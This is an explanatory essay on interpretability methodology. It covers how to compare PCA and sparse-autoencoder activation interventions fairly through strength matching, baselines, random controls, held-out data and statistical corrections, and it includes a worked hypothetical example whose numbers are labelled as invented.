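Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, showed that the choice of how to match two edits' strength can alter a conclusion even when the edits are very similar. Both edits used the same SAE and the same small group of latents, but the first computed the latents' values with the encoder and the second with a least-squares fit to the activation. They then rescaled the second edit to match the first. On 304 new subject–verb prompts for Llama-3.1-8B,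 the encoder's edit changed the answer in 175 cases. When they matched the total norm, the second edit failed to change 11 of those answers and changed one other. When they matched the KL divergence, the two edits agreed on every prompt.

On a small set of 24 prompts about gender, matching the norm separately at each token left the smallest average gap between the two edits, 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching KL and 0.085 for matching the total norm. The two edits pointed in almost the same direction on these prompts but distributed their norm differently across tokens. PCA and SAE edits differ from each other far more, so the matching rule probably matters more for them.

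The researcher should name one main matching rule in advance and report the results under the others as well. It also helps to report how many inputs could be matched under each rule, since Zhang and colleagues found that some edits could not reach the required KL divergence at any scale they tried. They treat KL matching as a diagnostic because it uses the model's output on the prompt being tested.

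### Give PCA the same handicap

If the researcher leaves an SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, swapping every latent can't reproduce the counterfactual activation, whereas swapping every component of a full PCA can. To test whether this limit explains a difference in scores, the researcher can remove it from the SAE or impose it on PCA.

Removing it means swapping the error together with the latents:

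h′ = h_b + Σ (z_i(h_c) − z_i(h_b)) w_i + (e_c − e_b)

Swapping all the latents then gives h_c exactly. The error may contain the concept, so this version needs its own control, in which the researcher swaps only the error.

Imposing the limit on PCA means swapping components of the SAE's reconstructions. Write r for the reconstruction, which is h − e. The handicapped PCA edit is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(r_c − r_b)

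With every component selected, this gives h_c + (e_b − e_c), the same result as swapping every latent and keeping the error. Both tools then use the same information and have the same end point. The two full swaps must therefore give identical answers on every prompt, which provides a check on the code.

A rougher handicap limits the mask to the leading components, with just enough of them to explain the same share of variance as the SAE. This matches how much variance is missing but not which directions it is missing from, since PCA loses its lowest-variance directions completely, while an SAE may lose a little of every direction. The rule also fails where massive activations dominate the variance, because it could leave PCA with a single component.

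Neither handicap makes PCA and the SAE equivalent. Working from the SAE's reconstructions might even help PCA, if the SAE discards variation unrelated to continents.

### Floors and ceilings

A Cause score of 40 could be good or poor, depending on what other edits achieve at the same layer. The following baselines provide that comparison.

| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No edit | Normal accuracy, and the score for doing nothing |
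| Full replacement | How far any swap at this layer and token can change the answer |
| Random subspace, equal rank or equal norm | The effect of disturbing the activation |
| Random latents, equal firing rate and norm | The effect of disturbing the dictionary |
| Rotated coordinates or random decoder directions, with a learned mask | What selection achieves without trained directions |
| Original coordinates, with a learned mask | Whether either tool is needed |
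| DAS | What a subspace fitted to the answers can achieve |

The random-direction baseline can be well above zero. In one test in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, swapping a single random direction in Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.583, compared with 0.883 for a single learned direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events, and a random direction also shifted the measure by 6.6 to 7.8 points at the higher steering strengths.

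Random subspaces can match PCA in rank or in norm, but not easily in both. In 2,304 dimensions, 20 random directions contain on average 0.9% of the squared distance between two activations, so swapping them moves the activation by about 9% of the distance. Matching a PCA edit that moves it by 77% would require nearly 1,400 random directions, or scaling up the 20-direction swap about eightfold. Reporting both versions is best.

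The method for drawing random directions also matters. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared two common kinds of control in 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B. Controls of the first kind were drawn uniformly from the whole space and were almost perpendicular to the steering direction, so beating them proves little. Controls of the second kind were constructed in the same way as the steering direction, but with random signs. A quarter of these had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering direction, which makes them partial copies of it. Every one that beat the steering direction's average effect had a cosine above 0.8. Reporting each control's cosine with the tested direction lets readers see which of these problems applies.

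Random SAE latents used as controls need to be ones that could have had an effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with 425,984 latents across a model's layers, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differed between the two inputs of a given example. Most latents drawn from the full dictionary would therefore have done nothing, so the study drew its controls from those that had differed on at least one training example. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) matched each tested latent with 20 others that were active about as often. It subtracted the controls' average effect from the tested latent's effect and divided the result by the standard deviation of the controls' effects, which puts different latents on one scale. Matching the norm of the edit as well would rule out the possibility that the tested latent has a larger effect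 only because its edit is larger.

### Held-out data, repeats and intervals

Selection and testing need separate data. Guo and colleagues chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured every effect on another 1,755. For continents, the data should be split by country rather than by city. If Lyon is in the training set and Paris is in the test set, a mask that has learned to move only "France" will seem to have learned "Europe". Holding out question templates also guards against components that work for only one wording. A claim about the tools in general needs held-out concepts too. The researcher could tune both methods on language and time zone, freeze the settings, and test them on continent.

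SAE results can vary with the training seed, and PCA results with the sample of activations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* trained three SAEs with different seeds on a robot model and repeated the latent selection for each. No more than two of the top five latents matched between any two SAEs, yet zeroing the selected latents cut the success rate by 67 to 89 points in all three. PCA needs the same test, with components refitted to new samples. Because individual components can rotate, the test should compare the effect of the whole subspace across refits.

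*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers typically report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, although it comes from a finite sample of pairs and often from a random search. A confidence interval for the difference between the tools is more useful than a separate interval for each. To compute it, the researcher tests both tools on the same pairs and resamples countries rather than prompts, because prompts about the same country are not independent tests. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled blocks of prompts that shared nouns.

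The number of random controls limits how strong the evidence can be. By the formula given earlier for random copies of a model, an edit that beats all B controls has a p-value of 1/(B + 1). *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions as controls. Its main effect varied little between them, from 4.84 to 5.06 in standardised units, but five controls can't give a p-value below about 0.17. With twenty, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. A researcher who tests two tools on six attributes, and so divides the 5% threshold by 12, needs at least 239 controls.

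Correcting p-values for the number of tests can change a result. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero at one of the lower strengths. After Holm's correction, both p-values rose to 0.0549, above the study's threshold. Testing every latent in a dictionary would need a much larger correction. Choosing a few latents on one set of prompts and testing only those on another keeps the correction small.

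None of this makes a result about one model apply to another. That takes more models.

### A hypothetical study of "continent"

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares PCA with an SAE at one layer of a model with 2,304 dimensions. Before any edit, the model answers 97% of the control questions correctly.

In the naive comparison, a classifier picks 20 principal components and 20 latents. The PCA swap gives the new continent in 78% of cases, and the SAE swap does so in 41%. The control questions remain correct in 62% of cases after the PCA swap and 91% after the SAE swap. PCA scores higher on Cause and on the average of the two scores, which is 70 for PCA and 66 for the SAE.

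The PCA edit moved the activation 77% of the distance to the counterfactual, and the SAE edit moved it 28%. The researcher therefore trains masks of many sizes for both tools and plots the curves. The table gives Cause scores on held-out countries.

| What the comparison holds equal (invented numbers) | PCA | PCA on reconstructions | SAE, error kept | SAE, error swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of at most 5 points | 24 | 23 | 47 | 36 |
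| Side effects of at most 10 points | 39 | 37 | 61 | 57 |
| Side effects of at most 20 points | 58 | 55 | 70 | 71 |
| Side effects of at most 40 points | 82 | 74 | 78 | 84 |
| Edit norm of 0.3 | 22 | 21 | 44 | – |
| Every coordinate swapped | 96 | 84 | 84 | 96 |

The researcher chose the 10-point limit as the main test in advance, and at that limit the SAE scores 22 points higher than PCA. Resampling countries gives a 95% interval of 12 to 32 points for the difference. Scores range from 55 to 66 across five SAE seeds and from 36 to 42 across five PCA samples.

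PCA overtakes the SAE only when the limit rises to 40 points. Its lead there comes from changing parts of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without access to those parts, PCA falls from 82 to 74 (second column), below the SAE's 78. The error-swapped SAE has no score at a norm of 0.3 because swapping the error alone moves the activation farther than that.

The baselines make the SAE's win less impressive. At the 10-point limit, a mask over random decoder directions scores 40, so training the SAE's directions added 21 points, about a third of its score. A mask over randomly rotated coordinates scores 33, so PCA's directions added only six points. The original coordinates score 43, slightly better than PCA. DAS, trained to preserve the control answers, scores 72, so the model separates continent from the other attributes better than either tool does.

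The naive and matched comparisons have different winners because they measure different things. PCA was better at transferring the continent along with much else about the city, while the SAE was better at transferring the continent alone. These numbers are invented, and different ones could have reversed the result.

### Does matching remove what makes each tool useful?

Practitioners could object that nobody uses these tools under such conditions. PCA is attractive because it takes little compute and loses no information, and the handicap removes the second advantage. An SAE is attractive because it is trained once, and then anyone can look up a latent for continents, sarcasm or Python errors without collecting labels. A learned mask needs labels and training for each concept, which is the work the SAE was supposed to avoid. If labels are available, DAS will often do better than both.

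The objection is a good reason not to report the handicapped score alone, because that score helps explain why two tools differ but is little help in deciding which one to use. However, the objection also conflates these two aims, which need different tests.

One aim is to locate a concept, which means finding the part of an activation that the model uses to answer "Europe". The result is a claim about the model, so a method's convenience matters little. If PCA seems to succeed only because its edit was larger, the claim is wrong. Matching edit sizes is therefore essential, and the comparison can fairly include a supervised method.

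The other aim is to have a catalogue where people can find features for concepts that nobody has labelled in advance, without much effort. A fair test for this aim would use each tool as people normally do and count all the time and compute it takes. A researcher could give people ten candidates from each tool for a new concept, with any available descriptions, and measure how often their choice passes the swap test and how long the search takes. The compute used to train the SAE would be divided among all the concepts that people look up. This test would reveal wrong labels and missing features, since, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the dictionary contains the feature someone wants. PCA might do worse still, because its components come without descriptions and usually mix several concepts. An SAE could therefore do worse than PCA in every matched comparison on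 "continent" and still be the better place to start looking for an unlabelled concept.
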